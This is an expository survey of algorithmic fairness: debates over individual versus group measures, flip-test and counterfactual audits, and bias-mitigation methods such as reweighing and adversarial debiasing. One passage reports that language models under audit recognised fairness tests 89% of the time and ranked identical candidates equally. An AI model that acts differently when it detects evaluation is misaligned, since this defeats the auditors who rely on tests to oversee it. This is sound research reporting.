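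The split depends on which groups the analyst compares. Dividing men and women further by race can raise the between-group part but never lower it, and the total stays the same. If the analyst kept dividing until every person was a separate group, the between-group part would equal the total. Finer groups therefore bring a group measure closer to an individual one, but they also make inequality between groups computationally harder to control.

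## Arguments over whether the conflict is one of principle

The proofs show when a classifier cannot satisfy both a given group measure and a given similarity metric, but not whether people who prefer different measures also hold different ideals of fairness. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that they need not. In his opening example, an employer adjusts a hiring model because it favours men, and a man who then misses out on an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. Binns argues that the answer to this complaint depends on why men's and women's applications differed, and that an employer who has settled that question will rarely have to choose between group and individual fairness.

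### Binns's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Individual fairness seems to rest on consistency, Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike. But the principle does not specify which differences matter. A man and a woman with the same record are alike only if one leaves out their sex, and consistency gives no reason to do so.
2. Egalitarianism, which people usually associate with group fairness, can supply the reason. Binns relies mainly on luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they result from bad luck and not from people's own choices.
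3. A decision-maker can build this view into a similarity metric. If two applicants have the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language, the metric can count that applicant as better qualified.
4. A defender of individual fairness might say that it alone treats people as individuals. Binns replies that even an individually fair model generalises, because it gives everyone with the same features the same result. Judging each case on its own would require a person who could consider facts that the model lacks.
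5. The decision-maker should therefore first decide why the groups differ. Either kind of fairness then offers a suitable measure.

Suppose applicants from one group score an average of 100 points lower than those from another on the SAT, a US admissions test. If a college decides that hardship caused the gap, it can require statistical parity or use a metric that treats a score of 1500 from the first group as similar to 1600 from the second. If it decides that personal choices caused the gap, it can compare raw scores or require calibration.

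| Assumed cause of group differences | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric based on raw records | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

On this view, conflicts arise between measures from different rows. The raw metric conflicts with parity, and the adjusted metric conflicts with calibration. Binns therefore expects very few real contexts where a group measure and an individual measure both apply and conflict.

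However, measures in the same row can also disagree. In the lending example, group B's average score is 12 points below group A's. If the lender adds 12 points to every score in group B, a cutoff of 60 approves six applicants in each group, but a cutoff of 70 approves five in group A and four in group B. In the other row, suppose 80% of applicants with an SAT score of 1500 would graduate in one group and 70% in the other. A model that predicts these chances is calibrated in both groups, but it gives different predictions to two applicants whom the raw metric treats as identical.

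A principle can also change when someone applies it to groups instead of individuals. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) gives the example of sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough. The obvious group version requires each group's average to be above a threshold. If the threshold is 50, a group of two people who have 20 and 100 meets the requirement because their average is 60, although one of them has far too little.

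### Two assumptions about the data

Binns's last step is close to an earlier argument by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They separate the qualities that a decision-maker would like to use, such as ability, from the recorded features that stand in for them, such as test scores. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so the decision-maker has to assume something about them. The paper describes two assumptions:

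- **"What you see is what you get"**: the recorded features reflect people's true qualities with little error.
- **"We're all equal"**: the true qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so large group differences in the record come from somewhere else.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) states the assumptions in terms of outcomes. The first is that the recorded outcome Y equals the true outcome Y′, and the second is that Y′ is independent of the person's group Z. For example, if police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, recorded reoffending can differ between groups that reoffend equally often.

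In the lending example, the assumption matters for the two applicants who score 50, one from each group. If the scores are accurate, the two are equally likely to repay and should get the same decision. Individual fairness based on the raw scores is then the appropriate measure, and lowering the cutoff for group B to 50 is unfair to the applicant in group A.

If the groups are equally creditworthy and the scores understate group B, the two applicants are not alike. The applicant from group B ranks sixth in their group, level with the person in group A who scores 65, while the applicant from group A ranks eighth. As long as the scores rank people correctly within each group, the lender is right to approve the applicant from group B and refuse the one from group A, and statistical parity is the appropriate measure.

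Friedler and her co-authors proved a guarantee for each assumption. If the record is accurate, a rule that treats people with similar records alike also treats people with similar true qualities alike. If the groups are alike in their true qualities, a rule that gives them similar distributions of decisions adds little difference between them.

Neither guarantee covers groups whose true qualities differ, but by less than their recorded scores do. Suppose six of the 12 points between groups A and B reflect a true difference. Using the raw scores would then favour group A, while parity would favour group B. If the lender adds six points to group B's scores and keeps the cutoff at 60, it approves five people in group B and six in group A. The scores are now correct, but the approval rates still differ by 10 percentage points.

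"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim. Someone may accept that the groups differ in ability but want decisions to ignore the difference because they blame it on circumstances outside people's control, such as poor schools. Friedler and colleagues use one assumption for both readings because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) separate the two readings in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* by distinguishing innate potential, realised ability and measured ability. "Life's bias" affects how far people realise their potential, and "measurement bias" affects how accurately the record shows their ability.

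Binns's lending example combines a distorted record with a real difference in how hard it is to repay. He imagines that women have worse repayment records partly because clerks gave men more time to pay, and partly because women are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. Correcting for the clerks' leniency makes predictions more accurate, because the leniency distorted the record. Ignoring the expenses makes predictions less accurate and may lead to more defaults, since the expenses do make repayment harder. A bank could reasonably correct for the leniency but hesitate to ignore the expenses.

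Hertweck and colleagues argue that the causes of group differences cannot alone determine whether parity is required. They give two counterexamples to the rule that parity is required exactly when the differences come from injustice or measurement error.

### One data set and one rule

Even if the principles agree, applying them can still produce a conflict, because a decision-maker has to choose one rule for one data set. Two managers at the lender could both be luck egalitarians and still disagree about whether the scores understate group B. One would keep the common cutoff of 60 and the other would lower group B's to 50, and the group B applicant who scores 50 would get a loan only under the lower cutoff. The managers cannot settle the disagreement from the data, since both have the same scores and neither can observe true creditworthiness. Friedler and colleagues likewise concluded that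 the choice of method must follow an explicit choice of assumption.

Binns accepts that particular measures conflict, that decision-makers must make contestable assumptions, and that people may rightly challenge a decision-maker's authority to make them. His main point is that a rejected applicant with a better raw score has to dispute the assumption about why the groups differ, and can't simply appeal to individual fairness.

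Binns's claim that real conflicts are rare has less support. He illustrates it with hypothetical cases at two extremes, where group differences come almost entirely from injustice or almost entirely from choice. Many real differences probably have both causes. In the six-point case above, a suitably adjusted individual measure conflicts with parity. Binns could answer that parity is the wrong group measure there, but his table has no group measure for mixed causes.

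### Fleisher's objections to individual fairness

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues against treating individual fairness as the definition of fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, yet those who would have succeeded can rightly complain. If the developers of a tool that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason, the tool still satisfies the Lipschitz condition because the differences between people's scores stay the same.

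The first case does not support preferring the usual group measures, because rejecting everyone also produces a statistical parity gap of zero and satisfies equalised odds. However, some group measures would detect the inflated risk scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry describes a strict form of calibration which requires, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 reoffend. Scores that were accurate before the increase would fail this test afterwards.

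Some researchers would say that the rejected applicants suffered a wrong other than unfairness. *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) defines fairness as partly a comparison between people, so a mistaken decision about one person is not unfair by itself. Fleisher replies that "unfair" is a natural word for the applicants' complaint, and that a definition that permits such treatment is less useful for making machine learning ethical. Whichever definition is better, a developer who checks only for similar treatment will miss both of Fleisher's cases.

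Fleisher also argues that a similarity metric depends on earlier judgements about what is fair. In his example, one university's model favours white applicants because racism at the university and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another university's model adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each model can satisfy the Lipschitz condition under a metric that takes race into account, so only a separate moral judgement can show that one metric is acceptable and the other is not.

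His last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee cannot choose between two applicants with equal grades and SAT scores, Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, but the committee still cannot choose. If indecision means that two applicants are equally far from an ideal student, Bridget must be as far from the ideal as Claire was both before and after the retake. No set of distances can meet both conditions, because the higher score moved Claire closer to the ideal.

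This objection is weaker in practice. The Lipschitz condition allows people at different distances from the ideal to have the same chance of admission, so the committee could use an approximate metric without having to prefer either applicant. Fleisher still regards a clear violation of individual fairness as evidence of unfairness, and he recommends using individual and group measures together.

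### Who decides which people are similar

Dwork and colleagues suggested that a metric could be the best approximation society agrees on. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects that people hold conflicting ideas of similarity and that some relevant experiences are subjective, so any practical metric will probably leave out something important. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) considers using expert judgements about who is equally deserving. For example, a recruiter might know that a machine-learning researcher with many citations is about as strong as a programming-languages researcher with fewer.

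Experts may also be prejudiced. Combining many people's judgements reduces random error, but Fleisher points out that it doesn't remove a bias they share. If most recruiters undervalue women's experience, their combined judgement will too, however many are consulted. He suggests adding group measures, which can reveal bias that is visible only across many decisions.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, considers learning the metric from data instead. The developer would then need to know that the algorithm producing the metric was fair, and using another metric to check it would lead to an infinite regress. Equally accurate models could also imply very different metrics. Letting each person choose a metric doesn't solve the problem, because someone who underestimates racism might choose one that hides their mistreatment.

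The choice of metric also allows manipulation. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) proves that individual fairness can be manipulated when a model predicts scores, and argues that some choices of features and metric make it a very weak requirement. These objections are strongest when a company chooses its metric privately, because outsiders cannot dispute it.

### Whether group measures could replace individual ones

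Eva's solution applies the idea of similar treatment to groups. His criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates, so it needs no similarity metric. In the lending example, half of each group would repay, so the base rates are equal. If the scores are percentage chances of repayment, they fail the criterion because the group averages, 64.5 and 52.5, differ by 12 points.

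The criterion depends on accurate base rates, so it again raises the dispute about whether to trust the record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also questions Eva's intuition that groups with different risks should get different scores. Airports screen everyone's bags although passengers pose different risks, and many people consider this fair.

Base rate tracking can also miss mistreatment within a group. If a lender swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a badly qualified applicant from the same group, the group's average score stays the same. Eva acknowledges this and replies that other group measures, such as error rates, would detect many such swaps. But a single swap in a large group would barely change the error rates, and the well-qualified applicant would still have lost a loan. Carey and Wu (2022) write in *The Fairness Field Guide* that statistical measures protect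 the "average" member of a group.

Ben-David and colleagues identify a formal difference between the two kinds of measure that remains even if both serve the same principle. Two people are enough to prove a violation of the Lipschitz condition, regardless of how others are treated, whereas no fixed set of people can prove a violation of statistical parity, because decisions about others can close the gap. A refused applicant can therefore point to a similar person who got a loan, but cannot use a parity gap to show that their own refusal was unfair.

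Removing evidence of unequal treatment doesn't always help the people who complained about it. If a lender approves one of 100 similar applicants, the other 99 can each point to the one who got a loan. The lender can satisfy individual fairness by refusing that person too, which hurts that applicant and helps nobody.

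## Audits that change only the protected attribute

An auditor who can run a loan classifier can test for unequal treatment by submitting the same application again with a different sex or race and comparing the two decisions. Repeating this for many applications gives the flip rate, the share whose decision changes. A refused applicant without access to the classifier has to find a similar person who got the loan to prove unequal treatment.

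### How a flip test works

Galhotra and colleagues built a tool called Themis that runs flip tests automatically. The auditor supplies the program and a list of valid values for each input. Themis then works as follows:

1. Generate an application by choosing a random value for every feature.
2. Run the program and store its decision.
3. Change the protected attribute to each of its other values, keep everything else the same, and run the program again.
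4. Count a flip if any of the new decisions differs from the first.
5. Repeat until the margin of error is small enough.

The margin of error for the flip rate is z√(p(1 − p)/r), where p is the share of tested applications whose decisions have flipped so far, r is the number tested, and z depends on the confidence level. If 11% flip, testing about 260 applications is enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points at 99% confidence.

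In 2017, Galhotra and his co-authors tested 20 classifiers trained on two standard datasets. The Adult dataset contains US census records, and the classifiers predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 borrowers with good or bad credit. Twelve classifiers used published methods for avoiding discrimination, and the other eight used ordinary learning algorithms. The table shows results for three of those trained on Adult.

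| Classifier | Attribute tested | Group gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree trained to avoid gender discrimination | Gender | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| The same decision tree | Race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Naive Bayes trained to avoid race discrimination | Race | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| The same naive Bayes classifier | Gender | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | Race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

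A developer who checked only the group gap would conclude that the decision tree hardly discriminated by gender, but changing only the gender altered more than one in nine of its decisions. Both fairness methods also left large differences on the attribute they did not target. Except for logistic regression, the ordinary algorithms typically discriminated less than the versions meant to be fair.

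Testing one attribute at a time can also miss problems. When Themis could change gender, race and marital status together, the decision tree's flip rate rose to 77.2%.

### Why opposite flips cancel

Galhotra and colleagues' theorem, that the group gap cannot exceed the flip rate over the full set of possible inputs, is easy to prove for two groups. Run every application twice, once as a member of group A and once as a member of group B. Let b be the share that the program approves only as A, and c the share that it approves only as B. The remaining applications get the same decision both times, so they contribute equally to the two approval rates. Therefore

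group gap = |b − c|

flip rate = b + c

Neither b nor c can be negative, so the gap cannot exceed the flip rate. The gap equals the flip rate when every flip favours the same group. If b and c are equal, the gap is zero however many decisions flip.

The formulas imply that changing gender flips the decision tree's output in one direction for about 5.9% of applications and in the other for 5.4%. For race, the gap is almost as large as the flip rate, so nearly all the flips favoured the same group.

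In a few of the study's results, including the naive Bayes result for gender, the gap is slightly larger than the flip rate. Themis estimates both numbers from random samples, and the theorem rules out a true gap larger than the true flip rate, so the excess must come from sampling error. The largest excess is 1.7 percentage points, far less than the difference of almost 11 points for the decision tree.

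Opposite flips can also mislead an auditor who uses a significance test. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) defines causal discrimination as any difference in predictions between people who differ only in race, but checks for it with McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction. A random forest passed with 392 flips, 208 one way and 184 the other (p = 0.236), while a linear discriminant analysis failed with 354, all in the same direction. Because McNemar's test checks for a group gap, an auditor who uses it should also report the total number of flips.

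### Real applicants and proxy features

The theorem compares two groups with identical features, because the auditor runs every application as both A and B. The gap between real applicants, whose features differ by group, has two parts:

gap = (A's approval rate − the rate A's members would have if treated as B) + (the rate A's members would have if treated as B − B's approval rate)

The first part is the effect of changing the protected attribute, which a flip test can detect. The second part comes from differences in the applicants' other features, which a flip test does not detect. The lending example, in which a lender scores ten applicants from each group, shows both parts.

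| | Cutoff of 60 for both groups | Cutoff of 60 for A and 50 for B |
|---|---|---|
| A's approval rate | 60% | 60% |
| A's approval rate if treated as B | 60% | 80% |
| B's approval rate | 40% | 60% |
| Effect of the attribute | 0 points | −20 points |
| Effect of other features | 20 points | 20 points |
| Statistical parity gap | 20 points | 0 points |

With a common cutoff, the whole gap comes from differences in the applicants' scores. Lowering B's cutoff leaves those differences in place and offsets them with an equal advantage for B, so the flip rate rises as the gap closes.

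Galhotra and colleagues describe a real case of the first kind. In 2016, Amazon used software to choose which areas would get free same-day delivery. The software excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood was included. A flip test on race would not have detected this, because the software did not use race as an input.

An auditor can look for indirect discrimination by changing the protected attribute together with the features that depend on it. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a hiring program that considers only an applicant's college rank, where a lower number is better, and years of experience. The program hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is above −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to an applicant's college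 rank.

The hiring program subtracts an applicant's college rank from their years of experience, so changing ethnicity alone never affects its decision. Adjusting college rank along with ethnicity flipped 2,250 of 30,000 decisions, or 7.5%. For example, an applicant with 13 years of experience from a college ranked 16th scores −3 and gets the job. If the same person had belonged to the other ethnic group, their college would have ranked 21st, and their score of −8 would have meant rejection.

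In this example, the effect of ethnicity on college rank is known exactly. With real data, the auditor has to decide which features are proxies. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a rejected applicant from the Adult data whose score rises from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to advance, once the auditor neutralises proxies for sex, age and race. This is strong evidence of discrimination only if those features do not also measure the applicant's ability to do the job.

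### Test cases that could not exist

Changing only the protected attribute can create a record with an impossible combination of attributes. The Adult data record some men as "husband", so changing only their sex produces female husbands. The training data contained no such people, so the classifier's decisions about them are poor evidence of how it treats real women. Akash and colleagues avoid this by also changing "husband" to "wife".

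Dahal and Kacker (2026), in *TabChange*, measured how often changing only the protected attribute makes a record inconsistent with patterns in the dataset. They extracted rules about which values occur together, then checked whether records still obeyed those rules after the change. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, all records still obeyed them after changing race, and 99.4% after changing sex. In German Credit, only 45% obeyed them after changing sex and 43% after changing age.

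The tool changes only the protected attribute if its statistical association with the other features is weak. If the association is strong, a neural network adjusts the related features too. On Adult, where sex is closely tied to the "husband" and "wife" labels, 99.8% of the adjusted records satisfied the rules. The German Credit failures occurred even though the tool had classed the associations as weak, so a weak association does not guarantee realistic test cases. But German Credit has only 1,000 records, so some of the extracted rules may be coincidences.

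Because the network learns these adjustments from correlations, it may change features that sex does not affect, and one of those changes could flip the decision.

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) matches women with similar men and compares the decisions within each pair, without changing the attribute of any record. The matching minimizes the total distance between paired people, as in the earthmover distance. For large datasets, a neural network generates approximate matches. The method works even if the classifier does not use sex as an input. Regulators also compare matched people.

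A classifier satisfies statistical parity if the number of women who do better than their male counterparts equals the number who do worse, but if both numbers are large, they can reveal discrimination within a group. In one example, a hiring model considers work experience and hair length. The women who did better than their counterparts tended to have much longer hair than the women who did worse. The women who did worse also had much less experience than the men they were matched with, which might justify the decisions. Black and her co-authors therefore treat such differences as a reason to investigate further.

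### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use a causal model to decide which other features should change. For a person in group A with features x, they require

P(Ŷ_{G←A}(U) = y | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ_{G←B}(U) = y | X = x, G = A)

for every possible prediction y. U stands for background factors that none of the recorded features cause. The subscript G←B means that the person's group is set to B and everything it affects changes accordingly. The calculation has three steps:

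1. Use the person's record to estimate their background factors.
2. Change their group in the causal model.
3. Recalculate the features that the group affects, and make the prediction again.

In one of the paper's examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars more, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Suppose a driver's preference for red is X = G + U, where U is aggressiveness and G is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. A driver in the group with X = 3 has U = 2. If the same driver had not belonged to the group, X would have been 2.

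| Risk score | Actual score | After changing only G | After changing G and its effect on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| X − G | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The first score ignores race, so it passes an ordinary flip test, but it fails counterfactual fairness because it overstates the risk of drivers in the group. The second score uses race to remove the irrelevant difference in taste, so it fails the flip test and passes counterfactual fairness. Two tests of how a model treats the same individual can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. In this case, deleting race from the data would make the insurer's prices less fair.

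*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) applies the same idea to individual complaints, using a causal model of how a different protected status would have changed the complainant's other attributes.

Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They assumed that race, sex and an unobserved factor, the student's knowledge, affect all three results. Simulating a change of race still changed the predictions of a model that left out race and sex. That model's root mean squared error was 0.894, compared with 0.929 and 0.918 for two counterfactually fair models and 0.873 for a model that used all the features, including race and sex.

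The simulation relied on the paper's own causal model, so its results are only as credible as that model. The paper acknowledges that infinitely many sets of causal equations can fit the same data, even data from experiments. Two auditors could therefore use models that fit equally well and disagree about which students the predictor treats unfairly.

### Whether counterfactual fairness is statistical parity

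Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that this causal machinery adds little to a much simpler group measure. Their argument has two parts:

1. A counterfactually fair prediction depends only on background factors that are independent of group membership. The predictions must therefore have the same distribution in every group, which is statistical parity.
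2. Any predictor that satisfies parity gives predictions that are independent of group membership. An analyst can treat those predictions as the background factor and build a causal model around them. Changing the group in that model has no effect on the prediction, so the predictor is counterfactually fair.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the second part. Silva, who was one of the authors of the original definition, gives a counterexample in which a predictor converts each person's score into standard deviations above or below their group's mean:

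Ŷ = (X − μ_G) / σ_G

If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the converted scores have the same distribution in each, so the predictor satisfies parity. For a man one standard deviation above the men's average, counterfactual fairness requires that he would have been one standard deviation above the women's average if he had been a woman. This holds if the correlation between a person's score as a man and the same person's score as a woman is 1, but if the correlation is 0.5, his expected position as a woman is only half a standard deviation above average. Nobody can measure this correlation because no one is observed as both a man and a woman.

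The disagreement is about who may choose the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter let the analyst build one to suit the predictor, and they accept earlier work showing that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the model is fixed in advance. A model built to fit the predictor does not help an auditor, who wants to know what would have happened to an applicant. Silva's objection is therefore decisive for auditing, and a parity gap of zero does not show that individuals would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group.

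Silva accepts the first part, but only for a simple case in which nothing else influences both the protected attribute and the other features, and the predictor uses only background factors. An auditor can then use a parity gap to show that a classifier is not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for university admissions and notes that parity is vulnerable to Simpson's paradox, in which an overall gap can shrink or reverse within subgroups. If women apply more often to competitive departments, they may have a lower admission rate overall even though every department treats men and women alike. This is still unfair under basic counterfactual fairness if sex affects the choice of department. Path-specific versions let the user accept some effects of the attribute, such as its effect on that choice, but Silva points out that they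 have no simple connection to parity.

### Newer tools that search for flips

Random testing is inefficient when flips are rare, because the number of possible inputs can be enormous. The datasets used in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) have between 9.2 million and 4 quadrillion possible records. Most modern test generators start with two records that differ only in the protected attribute, then make the same changes to the other features of both records to find a pair that gets different decisions.

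Du and Chen's tool, CausalFT, estimates which other feature the protected attribute influences most, then allows the two records to differ in that feature as well. Adding CausalFT improved existing generators in 1,209 of 1,296 experiments (93%) and found up to 420 more discriminatory cases. Some of the improvement may come from this broader definition of a discriminatory case. If two records differ in both age and marital status, a different decision is weaker evidence of age discrimination than if they differed only in age.

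*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) instead analyzes a network's calculations to find a value of the protected attribute that would change its output. Finding one such value proves that the network can treat two otherwise identical people differently, but one may exist even if a time-limited search doesn't find it.

These tools search where flips are likely and find more cases the longer they run, so the number of cases they find is not a flip rate. To estimate how many applicants are affected, an auditor should run a flip test on a random sample of real applications.

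Search tools are more useful for finding where a classifier discriminates. Akash and colleagues' tool, Remi, turns flipped pairs into rules. For the hiring program, one rule covered 301 of the 2,250 flips and described applicants with 12 to 15 years of experience from colleges ranked about 15th to 17th. They also tested Remi on 20 neural networks trained on the Adult data and on a bank's marketing data. Blocking automatic decisions in the regions the rules identified reduced discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%. The blocked cases go to human reviewers, who may also discriminate.

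*FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a tool that checks a dataset before the developer has built a final model, by training a neural network as a stand-in. On Adult, the network's output depended on the protected attribute by more than the tool's threshold of 0.1 bits for 96.0% of the cases analysed, and the disparate impact ratio was 0.581. The individual and group measures both indicate a serious problem. An output can depend on the attribute without the decision changing, so the 96.0% is not the share of decisions that would change if the attribute did.

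### Audits of language models

Auditors of large language models usually change an applicant's name, as economists have long done in experiments with fictitious job applications. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to call the applicant back. The study focuses on the average gap between the groups, but its counts also give the flip rates.

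| Model | Callback gap, White minus Black | Callback only with White name | Callback only with Black name | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 points | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 points | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 points | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 points | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

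GPT-oss-120b had no significant racial gap, but its flip rate was twice that of GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model with a significant gap in favour of White names. GPT-oss-120b offered callbacks to only 13% of applicants, and in about 60% of the pairs where anyone got a callback, only one applicant did. Gemma-4-31B had a significant gap in favour of Black names but the lowest flip rate of all 14 models. An employer who chose between GPT-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B by their average gap would pick GPT-oss-120b, even though its decisions changed far more often with the name.

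Some of these flips may have nothing to do with race. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, notes that language models can give different answers to the same question even at settings meant to prevent this, so it measures how often answers change by chance. It also swaps names within one sex and racial group, such as Keisha and Aaliyah. Gao and colleagues compared only names that differed in race or sex, so they cannot separate the effect of race from a general sensitivity to names. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) adds that a name rarely signals a single attribute. An applicant who lost a callback because of an arbitrary reaction to their name still has reason to complain.

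Invented cases may also understate the problem. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests models on 3,000 invented decisions in ten areas and on 300 criminal justice cases based on real records. GPT-5.2's flip rates were higher on the cases based on real records for every type of bias tested. However, some swaps replaced an MIT degree with one from a state university, which an employer might reasonably consider relevant.

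*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that the design of an audit can affect its results as much as the applicants' race or sex. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. When the models compared otherwise identical candidates side by side, they always ranked them equally, even if the only difference was a hobby. Asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Ranking identical candidates therefore gives no information about bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on rankings that hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality. In those rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic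 effect they measured.

These comparisons are also group averages. A model with as many opposite flips as GPT-oss-120b could produce the same result.

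## Experiments on methods designed to improve group fairness

Galhotra and colleagues found that a decision tree trained to avoid gender discrimination had almost no gap in outcomes between men and women, yet many of its decisions still changed when only a person's gender changed. Most bias-mitigation methods aim only to close a gap between groups, so their effect on individuals depends on how they close it. Reweighing, exponentiated gradient, adversarial debiasing and reject-option classification close it in very different ways.

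### Reweighing

Reweighing is a pre-processing method that leaves every training record as it is but changes how much each one counts. A record from group g with outcome y gets the weight

weight(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, and half of the 100 repaid.

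| Group and outcome | Actual records | Records if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| A, defaulted | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |
| B, repaid | 10 | 20 | 2.00 |
| B, defaulted | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |

In the weighted data, half of each group repaid. A mistake about a group B borrower who repaid now counts 2.7 times as much in training as a mistake about a group A borrower who repaid.

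The lender still applies one model to everyone. If that model does not take group as an input, applicants with the same features get the same decision, so its flip rate is zero. If it takes group as an input, reweighing can make group membership directly affect its decisions. Suppose people with higher incomes repay more often and group A has higher incomes. The weights make the two groups' overall repayment rates equal, so at any given income, group B has the higher repayment rate in the weighted data. A model trained on that data can learn to add a bonus for belonging to group B, and some decisions will then flip in that group's favour.

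Reweighing also has no effect if the groups already have equal recorded outcomes. In the lending example with ten applicants per group, half of each group would repay, so every weight is 1 and the 20-point gap in approval rates remains.

### Exponentiated gradient

Exponentiated gradient, the in-processing method of Agarwal and colleagues, looks for the lowest error rate that keeps group differences within a limit:

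minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y) subject to γᵢ ≤ εᵢ for every i

Each γᵢ is a group difference, such as the difference between group B's approval rate and the overall rate, and εᵢ is the largest value that the developer will accept. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, describe the procedure as a game between two parts of the program, a learner and an auditor:

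1. The learner trains a classifier to minimise a total cost. Each person's cost combines the prediction error with the effect of their decision on the group differences.
2. The auditor measures the group differences and raises the penalty on those that most exceed their limits. It updates the penalties by exponential factors, hence the method's name.
3. The learner trains a new classifier with the new penalties. If group B has too few approvals, for example, approving one of its members now costs less.
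4. The two parts repeat these steps until neither could improve its result by more than a small amount.

The final classifier is a random mixture of the models from different rounds. Suppose it contains three models with cutoffs of 55, 60 and 65, which it uses 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. An applicant who scores 62 has an 80% chance of approval, and one who scores 58 has a 50% chance. With a single cutoff of 60, these chances would be 100% and 0%. Because the Lipschitz condition concerns probabilities, the mixture can bring a classifier closer to satisfying it. The random draw can still approve one applicant and reject another who is identical.

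### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing, another in-processing method, trains two models at once. A predictor estimates the outcome, such as repayment, and an adversary tries to guess the person's group from the predictor's output. In simplified form, training adjusts the predictor to minimise

prediction error − λ × adversary's error

where λ sets how much weight fairness has. If high scores go mostly to group A, the adversary can guess the group from the score, and training pushes the predictor away from that pattern. Once the adversary can do no better than chance, the scores are close to statistical parity. To aim for equalised odds instead, the developer also gives the adversary the true outcome.

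The predictor will probably rely less on features that reveal the group, such as postcode, and more on features that are similar in both groups. Two applicants who differ only in postcode should then get closer scores. The order of applicants within a group can also change, because someone whose postcode had raised their score may fall behind someone in the same group with a better payment history. If the predictor receives the protected attribute as an input, it can also reach parity by adding a bonus to group B's scores. The adversary receives only the final score and cannot detect this bonus, so the flip rate may rise as the gap closes.

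### Reject-option classification

Reject-option classification is a post-processing method that approves everyone from the disadvantaged group (group B) whose score is within a margin θ of the cutoff and refuses everyone from the other group (group A) in the same range. This is equivalent to raising the cutoff by θ for group A and lowering it by θ for group B.

In the lending example, the common cutoff was 60. With a margin of 10, the rule covers scores above 50 and below 70. The lender now refuses the group A applicant who scores 65 and approves the group B applicant who scores 55, so each group has five approvals and the gap is zero. Only two of the twenty decisions change, but the five applicants with scores in that range would each get a different decision if they were in the other group, so the flip rate rises from 0% to 25%.

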